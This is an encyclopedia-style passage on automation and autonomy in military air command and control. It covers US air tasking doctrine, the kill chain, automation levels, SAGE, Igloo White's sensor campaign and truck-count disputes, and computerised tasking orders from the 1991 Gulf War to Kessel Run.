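# Automation and autonomy in military air command and control

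## How an air campaign is planned and directed

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander decides what forces do and directs them. In air warfare, this includes choosing targets, assigning aircraft and weapons to them, keeping friendly aircraft safely apart and defending against enemy aircraft and missiles. Air forces have used computers for parts of this work since the 1950s. Software now helps staffs plan sorties (single flights by one aircraft), finds possible targets in images and signals, proposes weapons to use against them and, in some air defence systems, fires the weapons. How much the software decides varies greatly by task.

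Most of the public record is American, because the United States publishes much of its military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should operate. This guidance does not prove how any staff actually worked in a particular war.

### Who commands, and from where

In an American operation, a joint force commander has charge of all the forces involved ("joint" means that they come from more than one service). This commander may direct air operations personally but normally appoints an air component commander to do it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019), the post usually goes to the officer who has most of the aircraft and the means to control them. That is nearly always the senior Air Force officer.

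*The Evolution of the Joint ATO Cycle* (Winkler, 2006), a staff-college thesis by a U.S. Air Force major, traces the idea of a single air commander to North Africa in 1943. American ground commanders there each controlled their own aircraft and would not give them up, so the Americans could not concentrate their aircraft against a much smaller German air force.

The air commander works from an air operations center, the headquarters that plans and directs an air campaign across a theatre. The U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024) divides the staff largely by how far ahead each division plans. A strategy division works on the long-range plan and guidance for the coming days. A combat plans division takes over for the last 48 hours before an order comes into force, and a combat operations division runs the 24 hours in which aircraft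 carry it out. The other two divisions handle intelligence and air transport, including refuelling. Lawyers, weather forecasters and liaison officers from the other services work alongside them.

Much of the planning work is done outside the headquarters running the campaign. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* reprints a 2011 speech by Major General Margaret Woodward about Operation Odyssey Dawn, that year's air campaign over Libya. Woodward credited a separate Air Force Targeting Center with roughly 75 percent of the targets and 90 percent of the weapon calculations. The service's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) prescribes "centralized command, distributed control, decentralized execution." Under this approach, one commander sets the direction, dispersed headquarters can take over parts of the planning and control, and subordinates decide how to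 carry out their own missions. Control is dispersed partly so that operations can continue if an enemy cuts the links to the central headquarters.

### The air tasking cycle

The center's main product is the air tasking order, the daily document that assigns aircraft, weapons, targets and times. Staffs produce it in a six-stage cycle.

The cycle starts with objectives. The joint force commander sets priorities and, on the air commander's advice, decides what share of the air effort each will get. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the objective is air superiority over a sector, so that friendly aircraft can operate there without prohibitive interference. One task is to destroy every enemy anti-aircraft missile radar that covers the sector. The strategy division writes this kind of guidance into a directive for the day.

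Target development turns a general description such as "every radar" into a list of specific places. Analysts work from a database of target records, each giving what a place is, where it is and whether forces may attack it. The army, the navy and other commands also nominate targets. A team in the combat plans division checks each nomination against the objectives, ranks those that pass and draws a "cut line" where it expects to run out of aircraft. The joint force commander, or a board acting for the commander, approves the list.

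In the third stage, specialists choose weapons (the services call this weaponeering). For each target they recommend exact aimpoints, a munition and a fuse setting, estimate the probability of achieving the desired effect, and record concerns about collateral damage, which is harm to civilians or civilian property. Meanwhile, the air commander converts shares of effort into numbers of sorties by type of aircraft. The other services report what they can lend and what they need, normally at least 36 hours before the flying day begins. Planners then combine this information in the master air attack plan, which matches the available forces to the ranked targets. The plan also adds tankers, surveillance aircraft and aircraft that suppress enemy air defences, so an attack on one radar can require several aircraft that never go near it.

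The fourth stage turns the plan into the order, and planning software compiles much of it. Two documents accompany the order. One sets out who may use which airspace and when. The other, the special instructions, covers matters such as how aircraft identify one another and the rules of engagement, which limit when forces may attack.

During execution, the fifth stage, crews attack the planned targets under the authority of the approved order. The combat operations division monitors the attacks and makes changes. This is called battle management, which means directing aircraft and weapons during the fighting rather than planning it beforehand. The staff can send an aircraft to a different target before take-off or in flight, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that someone must first check that its weapons and fuses suit the new target.

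The cycle ends with assessment, which uses two measurements. In the radar example, the proportion of known radars destroyed shows whether the task was done, and the proportion of friendly missions that enemy defences still spoil shows whether it helped. If the enemy had radars missing from the database, a staff could destroy every target on its list and still lose aircraft over the sector. Assessment also tends to run late because someone must first collect and analyse new intelligence.

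### Why it takes three days

An order normally covers 24 hours, and detailed planning starts about 72 hours before it takes effect, or 96 hours at some headquarters. The U.S. Air Force attributes this lead time to "the tyranny of time and distance," meaning that commanders have to plan far enough ahead to have aircraft and crews ready. The staff also needs time to assess earlier attacks, anticipate the enemy's next moves and fit in requests from the other services, most of which plan on a similar timetable.

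A new order has to be ready every day, so the orders overlap. On a Friday in the middle of a campaign, the center is assessing Thursday's attacks, carrying out Friday's order, producing Saturday's, matching weapons to targets for Sunday's and setting objectives for Monday's. Every center should expect to work on five orders at once, according to the 2024 U.S. Air Force manual. A long-range bomber based outside the theater may take off before the staff has published the order it will carry out.

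Some officers have long doubted that the work needs three days. Winkler quotes an Air Force chief of staff who complained in 1990, "We have hitched our jets to a hot air balloon." In Winkler's account, the 72-hour cycle dates from the Cold War, when the Air Force fitted it to the US Army's plans for a large land war, and the Air Force never seriously questioned it afterwards. When the cycle proved too slow, the services created special procedures to bypass it for urgent targets.

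This argument rests on the history of past campaigns, and the official explanation is also more asserted than demonstrated. But doctrine gives the critics some support. If a center can redirect an aircraft that is already in the air, a single strike does not need 72 hours. A large staff takes that long to coordinate a whole day's strikes with their tankers, their escorts and everyone else's requests. Faster software could plausibly shorten the staff work, but not the hours that crews spend loading bombs or flying to the target. The cycle has persisted despite the criticism. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the revision of the targeting doctrine approved on 1 May 2026 still moves targets through the same number of stages.

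### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that the staff knows about early enough to put into an order. Dynamic targeting deals with those that appear or change too late for that. A staff can plan days ahead against most mobile targets, while a building that analysts have watched for weeks may become a target only when a particular person walks into it. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to assume, as people often do, that deliberate targeting means buildings and dynamic targeting means vehicles.

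To have aircraft available for late targets, planners keep armed aircraft on alert on the ground, schedule missions that take off without a fixed target, or divert aircraft from less important tasks. Under the doctrine, dynamic targeting follows essentially the same steps as deliberate targeting but on a different timeline. In principle, a newly found target gets the same checks in minutes as one planned days ahead. The doctrine does not establish whether the checks are as good when done that quickly.

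The compressed sequence is called find, fix, track, target, engage, assess, or colloquially the kill chain. It covers the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. An invented case shows how the steps fit together.

At 14:05 a surveillance drone's radar shows a large vehicle in a valley where intelligence officers had expected mobile missile launchers. This is the find step, and it yields only a possible target. In the fix step, the combat operations division reassigns a second drone to point its camera at the valley. Analysts identify the vehicle as a launcher, measure its position precisely enough for a weapon to hit it, and estimate that it will stay for about forty minutes. All later steps depend on this positive identification being correct.

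Tracking means keeping sensors on the launcher without a break. At 14:16 it drives behind a ridge and the camera loses it. The analysts cannot assume that the next large vehicle to come out is the same one, so they go back to the fix step. By 14:21 they have found the launcher again.

The target step is often the longest. Staff officers check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement, the position of friendly troops and the likely harm to a farm 300 metres away. They also look for aircraft that could attack. Two fighters on their way to bomb a bridge could arrive in nine minutes, and an armed drone with a smaller warhead could arrive in twenty. Each option is a course of action, a proposed way of doing a task that here specifies the aircraft, weapon and route. The officers choose the fighters, confirm that the bombs and fuses suit a vehicle, and ask for approval. The air commander has delegated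 that decision to the chief of combat operations, who approves the attack at 14:30. Some politically sensitive targets would need approval from above the joint force commander.

To engage, the center sends the order to the pilots and makes sure they have received and understood it. Someone confirms once more that the target is hostile, and the lead pilot releases a bomb at 14:41. The drone stays overhead to assess the result. If its pictures show the launcher burning, the fighters can go back to their bridge. If the pictures show a near miss, the staff must decide quickly whether to attack again.

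In practice, the steps rarely follow one another so neatly. An armed drone may find and fix a target almost simultaneously, and a staff in a hurry will run several steps in parallel. Other countries use close variants of the sequence. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016), Italy lists an extra step, "exploit", between engaging and assessing. It also insists that in dynamic targeting, positive identification belongs to the fix step, before anyone begins choosing a weapon.

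### Automation, autonomy and decision support

Software can take part in any of these steps. Automation is the use of a machine to do a defined task that a person would otherwise do, such as adding up the fuel that a day's sorties need. A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine operates without further human direction. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. By that definition, a fairly simple gun that fires at whatever crosses its radar beam is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that navigates by itself to a target an officer has chosen is not.

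The same software can operate with more or less autonomy. Suppose an air defence radar detects a contact 60 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres a second, so it will arrive in four minutes. A program compares the contact's speed, height and course with stored patterns, labels it a probable cruise missile and selects an interceptor. These steps are the same whatever the degree of autonomy, which depends on what the program does next.

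| Setting | What the program does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Displays the label and recommends an interceptor; the operator must give the firing command | No shot |
| Act on approval | Prepares the launch and waits for a yes | No shot |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the launch and fires after 20 seconds | The interceptor launches |
| Act alone | Fires, then reports | The interceptor launches |

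The first two settings keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. The third puts the human on the loop, meaning that the machine attacks unless a person stops it. This reverses the effect of hesitation. If the operator is confused or busy with another contact, a real missile will get through under the second setting, while under the third the system will shoot down an airliner that the program has mislabelled. Some air defence systems in service have automatic firing modes of this kind.

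*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater robots, set out the ten-level scale of automation that is usually used to compare such differences. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. In the later wording that most writers use, the computer suggests a single option at level 4, carries it out if the person approves at level 5, gives the person a limited time to veto it at level 6, and acts first and tells the person afterwards at level 7. The four settings in the table correspond to levels 4 to 7.

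A single number does not show how much of each function is automated. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be automated to a different level. When the radar is set to act on approval, the program gathers and analyses information with almost no human involvement, and waits for a person only at the decision.

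Software might handle the launcher in the valley in the same way, spotting the vehicle, labelling it, estimating the danger to the farm and ranking the fighters above the drone before the chief of combat operations sees anything. That officer would still be in the loop, but would have to take the identification on trust if shown only a label, a map reference and a recommended weapon. An officer who can watch the video for two minutes may notice that the supposed launcher is a crane.

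## The first computerised systems: SAGE and Igloo White

Software has gathered and analysed information for human decision-makers since the 1950s, when the U.S. Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). This network of radars and computers was meant to stop Soviet bombers from reaching North America with nuclear weapons. A decade later the Air Force tried something similar for attack with Igloo White, in which computers in Thailand processed signals from sensors scattered in the jungles of Laos so that aircraft could bomb passing trucks. SAGE never faced a real raid, but Igloo White ran for more than four years of war, and officials disagreed throughout about what it was achieving.

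### SAGE: from radar echo to interceptor

Before SAGE, crews at individual long-range radar stations tracked aircraft and directed fighters by hand. *The SAGE Story*, a short history by MITRE, a research organisation that grew out of the project, lists high-speed interception and low-altitude radar cover among the problems that prompted the new design. Low-flying bombers stay below a distant radar's horizon, so defenders need many radars close together, and because a fast bomber soon leaves each radar's area, someone has to combine all the radars' reports quickly.

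The Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up the Lincoln Laboratory to work on this. Its engineers first tested the idea on a small network, the Cape Cod System, which could track 32 aircraft. According to *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a document from the computer maker Burroughs, the results so impressed the Air Force that it adopted the laboratory's whole plan. The first parts of SAGE began operating in mid-1958.

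Equipment at each radar station turned the echoes into digital messages and sent them by telephone line to a direction center, the headquarters for one sector of airspace. There a very large IBM computer linked successive echoes that seemed to come from the same aircraft into a "track" with a position, speed and heading. Hemphill reported in *NORAD Breeds Electronic Watchdog*, a newspaper article of the period, that the system took 15 seconds to register the situation in a sector. A bomber flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers nearly four kilometres in that time.

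Operators watched the tracks on screens, and each had a light gun, a hand-held light detector that selected the symbol it was pointed at. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes operators using it to request information about an aircraft and to assign it an identification number. Meanwhile, the computer worked out which defences were within range, according to the Wikipedia article *Semi Automatic Ground Environment*. An operator chose one and gave the command to attack, and the system sent the order to the site by teleprinter. The choices included squadrons of crewed fighters, the Army's Nike missiles and the Air Force's BOMARC, a long-range winged missile.

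At first the computer's part ended with that message. Later additions let the computer send tracking data straight to BOMARC missiles and some fighters in flight, correcting their autopilots without an operator's help. Suppose a bomber is 300 kilometres from a BOMARC site and flying directly towards it at 250 metres a second. The missile averages 750 metres a second, so the two close at 1,000 metres a second and should meet after five minutes, 225 kilometres from the site. Two minutes after launch, the bomber turns north. It will no longer reach the expected meeting point, so the computer uses the next radar returns to calculate the bomber's new track and a new course for the missile.

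SAGE kept a human in the loop, but the operator had no independent view of the aircraft and chose from tracks the computer had assembled and defences it had listed.

### Whether SAGE would have worked

When the Air Force finished deploying SAGE in 1963, the system had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centers and three combat centers, which supervised the direction centers. According to MITRE, it cost more than the Manhattan Project.

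The Cape Cod trials showed that a computer could combine reports from several radars and keep track of a few dozen aircraft. This was a considerable technical achievement, but weak evidence of how such a system would perform in a nuclear war. A real attack could have involved radio jamming, more aircraft and the loss of radars and telephone lines, and no peacetime trial could reproduce all of these at once.

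The direction centers were also vulnerable. Their concrete buildings could withstand 5 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, according to another version of the Wikipedia article *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment*. A one-megaton airburst can produce that pressure about seven kilometres away, so an attacker would not have needed great accuracy. The center at Minot, North Dakota, shared its base with the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, which made the base an obvious target even without the center. The Air Force later built a smaller back-up network, BUIC, which is the subject of the Burroughs document.

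Ballistic missiles undermined SAGE more than any flaw in its computers did. By 1963 they were the main Soviet threat, and SAGE could not stop them. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Air Force closed the Minot center that May, after less than two years, and the center at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in July, three and a half years after it opened. Other centers mostly watched for Soviet bombers, which never came, and stayed in service until the 1980s.

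### Igloo White: from sensor to air strike

North Vietnam supplied its forces in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through southern Laos. In 1966 a group of American scientists concluded that bombing North Vietnam was having no real effect on the fighting in the South. They recommended a barrier of sensors, mines and aircraft across the supply routes instead. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign, recounts that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had already decided to test the idea. The scientists warned that the enemy might trick the sensors or find routes they did not cover, and the enemy did both.

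The system went into operation in December 1967. Aircraft dropped two main kinds of sensor. Acoustic sensors hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up sound, while seismic sensors stuck nose-first in the soil and picked up vibrations. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand, where two IBM computers stored them for analysts to interpret. By the dry season of 1970–71, more than 800 of these sensors were in the field.

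A single signal was of little use, because an acoustic sensor could pick up noise from a kilometre away in any direction, and an analyst who did not know the local roads might be unable to place it. A row of sensors along a road was much more useful, because trucks set them off in order. Task Force Alpha, the unit that ran the center, used such rows in a technique called Commando Bolt. Its planners laid up to four rows along a busy road, each with three to six sensors about 200 metres apart, and chose aiming points in advance.

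Suppose a convoy sets off the first sensor in a row at 22:00:00 and the fourth, 600 metres further on, at 22:02:30. It is travelling at four metres a second, or about 14 kilometres an hour. If the next aiming point is 2.4 kilometres beyond the fourth sensor, the trucks should reach it ten minutes later, at 22:12:30.

An intelligence officer watching the display judged whether the signals came from a convoy and used the computer to predict when and where the trucks would arrive. Beside that officer, a strike controller, usually an experienced fighter pilot, radioed the aiming point and time to waiting aircraft. Each crew entered these into a small onboard computer, which gave the course, height and speed needed for the bombs to land as the trucks arrived. Air Force F-4 crews had no radar that could detect moving trucks. They relied on loran, a radio navigation system, and could release their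 bombs without seeing anything on the road.

| Step | SAGE | Commando Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting something | Radar | Ground sensors |
| Estimating position and speed | Computer | Computer, with an intelligence officer interpreting the signals |
| Judging what it is | Operator | Intelligence officer |
| Choosing and ordering the attack | Operator, from defences the computer listed | Strike controller |
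| Steering to the target | Pilot or, later, the ground computer through the autopilot | Aircrew, on a course from the onboard computer |

The prediction depended on the trucks keeping a constant speed. If the convoy in the example slowed by a tenth, it would be 240 metres short of the aiming point when the bombs landed. The Air Force therefore scattered small bomblets over a wide area, but their fragments did little harm except to tyres, radiators and fuel tanks. Navy and Marine Corps aircraft dropped 500-pound bombs, which could wreck a truck but needed almost a direct hit. Analysts credited 1,848 of these attacks in the 1969–70 dry season with destroying or damaging 888 trucks.

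Most strikes did not work this way. Task Force Alpha directed aircraft itself during the first dry-season campaign, but afterwards it usually passed its information to the headquarters near Saigon or to controllers in a converted transport aircraft, who decided what to attack, and this took time. In a test in May 1970, an aircraft that monitored the sensors directly could alert a gunship before the last of five trucks had passed. When the same kind of information went through Nakhon Phanom, the airborne controllers received it an average of 13 minutes after the last truck had passed. A truck moving at four metres a second would travel another three kilometres in that time.

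### How the Air Force counted trucks

The Seventh Air Force, which ran the air campaign, claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over four dry seasons. Its highest total was more than 19,000 in 1970–71, even after analysts tightened the counting rules and removed 1,500.

The count began with aircrews' reports, made mostly at night and over jungle. Analysts converted trucks, fires and secondary explosions (fuel or ammunition on the ground set off by a bomb) into tons of lost supplies. In the first campaign, they counted a destroyed truck as 2.09 tons and a damaged one as 0.52. Later, they counted each secondary explosion or fire in a storage area as 750 pounds, then raised the figure to 1,000 pounds after 24 March 1970 because new intelligence suggested that the enemy was storing more in these places. The change may have been reasonable, but it raised the estimated loss from each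 explosion or fire by a third without any improvement in the bombing.

Task Force Alpha also used its sensors to estimate how many supplies were getting through. Analysts subtracted the number of trucks that aircrews reported destroyed from the number the sensors had apparently detected, then multiplied the remainder by an average load. The Air Force measured its success largely with figures that the system itself produced, so exaggerated kill reports made the barrier look more effective. Undiscovered roads had the same effect, because trucks on them were never counted.

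The estimates of deaths were less reliable. For the first campaign, the staff assumed that air attack had killed 5 percent of the soldiers travelling down the trail, added likely deaths per bomb for various types of target, and arrived at 20,723 deaths. Nalty calls this "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics." The staff later stopped producing such estimates.

Independent checks gave little support to the claimed truck kills. During six weeks of the 1969–70 season, reconnaissance aircraft photographed at dawn the places where crews had reported kills. The photographs confirmed 7 of 103 kills. The true figure was probably higher, because crews may have given the wrong coordinates, bad weather delayed some flights, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle. The Air Force did not reduce its totals. Gunship crews later tried to record their attacks on videotape, but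 interpreters could verify no more than half the reported hits, and a hit did not necessarily destroy the truck.

The claims are harder to reconcile with the size of the truck fleet. Task Force Alpha estimated in 1971 that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. The first claim for that dry season was 20,926 destroyed or damaged, roughly six times as many. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, although some damaged trucks must have gone back into service and crews could have hit the same one twice. General William Momyer, a former Seventh Air Force commander who thought the campaign a success, later said that claims had at times been double the enemy's entire inventory.

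The Central Intelligence Agency rejected the whole method as a "numbers game." Its analysts looked instead at what the enemy could do in South Vietnam. They concluded that enough supplies were arriving for North Vietnamese forces to fight when they chose, and that occasional shortages came mostly from events inside South Vietnam, such as allied ground operations. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, sided with the Air Force.

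The CIA's test was better because it did not depend on the sensors or the pilots, but it could not fully distinguish a shortage of supplies from a decision to wait. Defense Department reviewers faced this problem when they considered why North Vietnam had launched no major offensive since 1968. The North's forces might have been short of supplies or building up stocks until the Americans left.

### Deception and missing roads

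North Vietnamese soldiers learned to recognise the aircraft that planted sensors. According to Major General Dinh Duc Thieu, who ran North Vietnam's military supply department, these aircraft dived at a shallower angle than bombers and the objects they dropped seemed to fall more slowly. Once soldiers knew roughly where a sensor had landed, they could destroy it, avoid it, or leave it in place and play recorded truck noises near it.

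Other tricks affected the kill count directly. Soldiers built dummy truck parks with vehicles of wood or canvas, and sometimes put cans of fuel inside wrecked trucks. When gunfire ignited the fuel, the fire blinded the aircraft's infrared sensors and looked like a fresh kill. The North Vietnamese also exploited the gunships' timetable. These slow aircraft were the most successful truck hunters, but they needed darkness for protection from anti-aircraft guns, so convoys set out shortly before dusk.

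Some sensor errors occurred without any enemy action. One type of sensor detected the electrical ignition of petrol engines but could not detect diesel engines. In a 1971 test, about 80 percent of this sensor's signals matched those of other sensors, and weather and lightning caused about 8 percent false alarms, according to *Igloo White* (1971), a wartime Air Force study. The officer in charge of targeting at Nakhon Phanom recalled that voices on the acoustic sensors' tapes might belong to North Vietnamese soldiers, or might be radio interference from an air base in Thailand or the Saigon police.

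A more serious failure became clear on 30 March 1972, when North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery. The Air Force's Pacific commander asked how the sensors had missed so much equipment. C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at the commander's headquarters, answered that the sensors had not failed, but that they covered only the roads the Air Force knew about. He said his colleagues had wrongly assumed that the sensors covered the whole road network. He thought more reconnaissance and many more sensors could have detected the build-up, but that the expense and loss of life would have been prohibitive.

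Sensors had worked better at Khe Sanh, a Marine base that North Vietnamese troops besieged in early 1968. The sensors showed patterns of enemy movement and provided targets for artillery and aircraft. The enemy at Khe Sanh had gathered around one known place, whereas in Laos analysts had to find the routes before they could monitor them.

Igloo White cost more than planned. According to *Igloo White* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara had expected the whole barrier, including a manned section in South Vietnam, to cost about $1 billion. Sensors, computers and other surveillance equipment alone cost $1.68 billion. Guided bombs and changes to aircraft added $450 million, and operations cost about $200 million a year. Anti-aircraft guns shot down more than 150 aircraft over four dry seasons.

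People with access to the campaign's records still disagreed widely about its results. The Seventh Air Force calculated that bombing and the enemy's own consumption on the way had left only 11.7 percent of the supplies that entered Laos in the 1970–71 season. Momyer later estimated that about a quarter of the supplies reached the troops. Thomas Thayer, who had headed the Pentagon office that analysed the war, thought that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail had reached the battlefield. The Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968–69 believed that air power could impede only 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's supply effort.

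Colonel Herman Gilster, a wartime Air Force analyst, argued five years after the campaign that the supplies getting through had fallen sharply from 1970. He suggested that North Vietnam might even have invaded in 1972 because its stocks were running down. Nalty concludes that the bombing did no more than inconvenience the enemy. The invasion fits Nalty's view more easily, since an army losing nearly nine-tenths of its supplies would have struggled to mount one. Gilster's argument cannot be ruled out, but it relies on the same doubtful figures for supplies. There is good evidence that the campaign delayed deliveries and made them more costly, but the evidence that it destroyed anything like 46,000 trucks is poor.

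### Westmoreland's forecast

In October 1969, while these campaigns were still under way, General William Westmoreland predicted that the rest of the battlefield would soon work on similar principles. He had commanded American forces in Vietnam until mid-1968 and was now the Army's chief of staff. His speech to Army supporters, which a magazine reprinted as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, described battlefields under constant surveillance, where computers and data links would help locate, track and target the enemy almost instantly. He expected that the first shot would nearly always kill and that armies would have less need for large forces to pin an enemy down. He said that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield."

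The forecast was less extreme than this phrase suggests. Westmoreland acknowledged that infantry still bore the brunt of the fighting in Vietnam, and he expected armies to keep needing mobile troops. The speech proposed an automated system to help commanders make better decisions, not to make decisions for them. The Army committed people and money to the idea, appointing a general to coordinate the work and setting up a test centre at Fort Hood in Texas. *The Field Artilleryman* (U.S. Army Field Artillery School, 1971) ran three articles on the new surveillance equipment in its March issue, including one on using ground sensors to help artillery hit its target with the first round.

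Westmoreland's forecast was wrong about the timing. The invasion of 1972 came less than three years after his speech, and the South Vietnamese never took over the Igloo White network. By 1979, no army had anything close to the battlefield he had described. Drones, satellite links and guided weapons later supplied much of the equipment, so that part of his forecast looks far better now than it did then.

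The weaker part of Westmoreland's vision was his confidence about finding the enemy. He imagined a force that could "destroy anything we locate," and treated location as a problem that sensors were well on the way to solving. In Laos, a faster computer or a more accurate bomb would not have helped to hit a convoy on a road that nobody had found, or helped an analyst to tell a truck from a recording of one.

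## Computers and the daily air tasking order

Igloo White's computers helped aircraft attack one convoy at a time, whereas an air tasking order covers a whole day's flying. In the 1991 Gulf War, American staffs used computers mainly to type up the finished order and send it out. They worked out most of the plan with pencil drafts, worksheets and telephone calls. Later software took over more of the planning, but there is little public evidence of how well it works.

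### Writing the order in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study by civilian and military analysts, describes how the air headquarters in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, produced each day's air tasking order.

A small planning group drafted the master attack plan. Overnight, officers who knew each type of aircraft chose weapons and aimpoints, arranged escorts and filled in a worksheet for each mission. At about 04:30 they passed the worksheets to another office. Its staff added tankers and airspace arrangements and typed everything into the Computer Assisted Force Management System (CAFMS), which sent the air tasking order to the air bases. The order was due out at 18:00 and took effect at 05:00 the next morning, so crews with the earliest targets had about eleven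 hours to prepare.

On some days the order ran to about 1,000 pages. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*, a column published soon after the war, described it as a 600-page printout. Each mission had a few lines of text in a fixed format. The first line gave details such as the mission number, call sign, type of aircraft and weapons, and the next gave the target and the time of attack.

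Mistakes could survive all this copying. The plan for 21 January had F-16s attacking near Baghdad and F-111s near Tallil, about 200 miles and eleven hours apart. Staff assigned the same radar-jamming and radar-attack missions to protect both groups, which was impossible, and the published order repeated the error. The order also sent the F-111s to a different airfield from the one in the plan, and the survey's researchers found no record of why. In a draft for another day, planners gave a chemical weapons bunker the catalogue number of the airfield around it, but officers corrected that mistake on the worksheets.

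### Why aircraft carried the order to the carriers

The U.S. Navy's aircraft carriers had no CAFMS terminals. In 1989 the Air Force and Navy had installed the system on a command ship, USS *Mount Whitney*, which received an order for 1,000 sorties by satellite, but neither service then equipped the carriers or trained their crews. The Navy had some reason to hesitate, because the software on European terminals did not work with terminals in the Pacific, and a carrier might serve in both regions within a few months.

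During the build-up to the war, the Navy tried several other ways to receive the order. The standard military message network was too slow. Another network had an unreliable satellite link and could not handle such a long message. Sending the order through the Pentagon took too long, as did converting it to the Navy's own message format and punching it onto paper tape. In the end, crews flying S-3s, small carrier-based jets, collected the order by hand every day, which proved the fastest method.

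The Air Force also kept courier flights to some of its land bases as a backup, but couriers could not help when the headquarters finished the order late. On 23 January the Navy's commander in the region, Vice Admiral Stanley Arthur, complained that the delays had "been driving all of us to distraction."

### Changing the plan by telephone

Planners had spent five months preparing the first two days of the campaign, and those days went largely as planned. The staff logged no changes on the first day and changed only 68 of 2,900 planned sorties on the second. The third day's order was the first the staff had to complete during the fighting. They expected turning the worksheets into an order to take two or three hours, but it took nine or ten. At 22:00, four hours after the deadline, less than half of the order was ready. Major General John Corder, the director of operations, sent it to the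 bases unfinished.

The headquarters had designed its planning process for at most 2,400 sorties a day, but by the tenth day Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who led the planning group, was asking for more than 3,000. Over 43 days, the staff planned 116,818 sorties and logged changes to 22,942 of them, or just under a fifth. About 41 percent of the logged changes affected the target or the timing, which caused crews the most trouble. The log missed some changes, and the survey's researchers had to estimate how many aircraft some entries covered.

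Bad weather forced many changes, affecting nearly 400 sorties on the fifth day alone. Others came about because Glosson wanted to hit the most important targets quickly, fearing that a political settlement might stop the campaign within days. His planners often telephoned the bases directly instead of waiting for the next order. Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, his chief planner, recalled that when clouds covered Baghdad, Glosson asked for 34 new targets for the F-117 stealth aircraft and joked that Deptula had twenty minutes to find them.

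Late changes to the tasking order made it harder for crews to prepare. F-15E units wanted at least six hours' notice to study the target and load suitable weapons. F-117 officers said more than four changes became dangerous, because they had to rush their plans for avoiding enemy defences and other aircraft. F-111 officers complained of calls about missions that the operations staff in Riyadh did not know about, so the units had to find their own escorts.

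Glosson thought the difficulty was exaggerated. He argued that if clouds hid a target one night, a crew could attack it the next night with the same plan. His argument is fair for postponed attacks, but it does not apply to a new target added shortly before take-off. One of his planners later said that some colleagues had wanted to leave the published order alone and move missed targets to a later day. The survey did not establish whether the changes made the bombing more effective, but its figures show that the published order was often out of date by the time aircraft took off.

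Tankers caused some of the worst problems. The original plan matched tankers to attack aircraft almost to the minute, so a change to one attack could upset several others. Planners solved this partly by assigning tankers to set areas instead of to particular attacks. They also cut planned tanker sorties from 270–290 a day to about 250, which left some in reserve. Both measures made the plan less efficient on paper so that it could absorb changes.

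### TBMCS and the failed upgrade

By 1998 the Air Force had a better planning network, the Contingency Theater Automated Planning System. Route Fifty's *DOD task order system is ready for Iraq air strikes* (1998) described portable workstations that drew on databases of aircraft, weapons, terrain and targets. The system could also send the air tasking order to carriers by satellite, so no one had to deliver it by air.

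The Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS) came next, though sources disagree about when it entered service. An officer who later commanded the American air operations center in Qatar dated its first use there to the 1990s, while GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run’s New Software* gives 2000. Staff used TBMCS to produce the air tasking order and the accompanying airspace order, and used a separate program, the Master Air Attack Planning Toolkit, for the attack plan. TBMCS stayed in use for two decades, but it was hard to learn and improve.

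In 2013 the Air Force hired Northrop Grumman to upgrade the wider set of systems in its air operations centers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the upgrade, called AOC 10.2, was meant to improve cybersecurity and give the centers an open design, which generally makes it easier to add software from different suppliers. Its estimated development cost rose from $374 million to $745 million. The DoD Inspector General's *A Critical Change to the Air Operations Center-Weapon System Increment 10.2 Program* (2017) reported a three-year delay.

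The Air Force cancelled the contract that July. A spokeswoman quoted in *Air Force Cancels Northrop Air Operations Network Upgrade* (2017) said the service could deliver new software faster by developing it in smaller steps. Senator John McCain said in a statement that the Air Force had spent more than half a billion dollars over ten years without getting "any meaningful capability," according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Air Force Cancels Air Weapons System After Sinking More Than $500 Million*.

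### KRADOS and tanker planning

The Air Force gave much of the work to Kessel Run, its own software development unit. Kessel Run releases programs in small pieces, watches how staff use them and then revises them. Its main product for air operations centers is the Kessel Run All-Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS).

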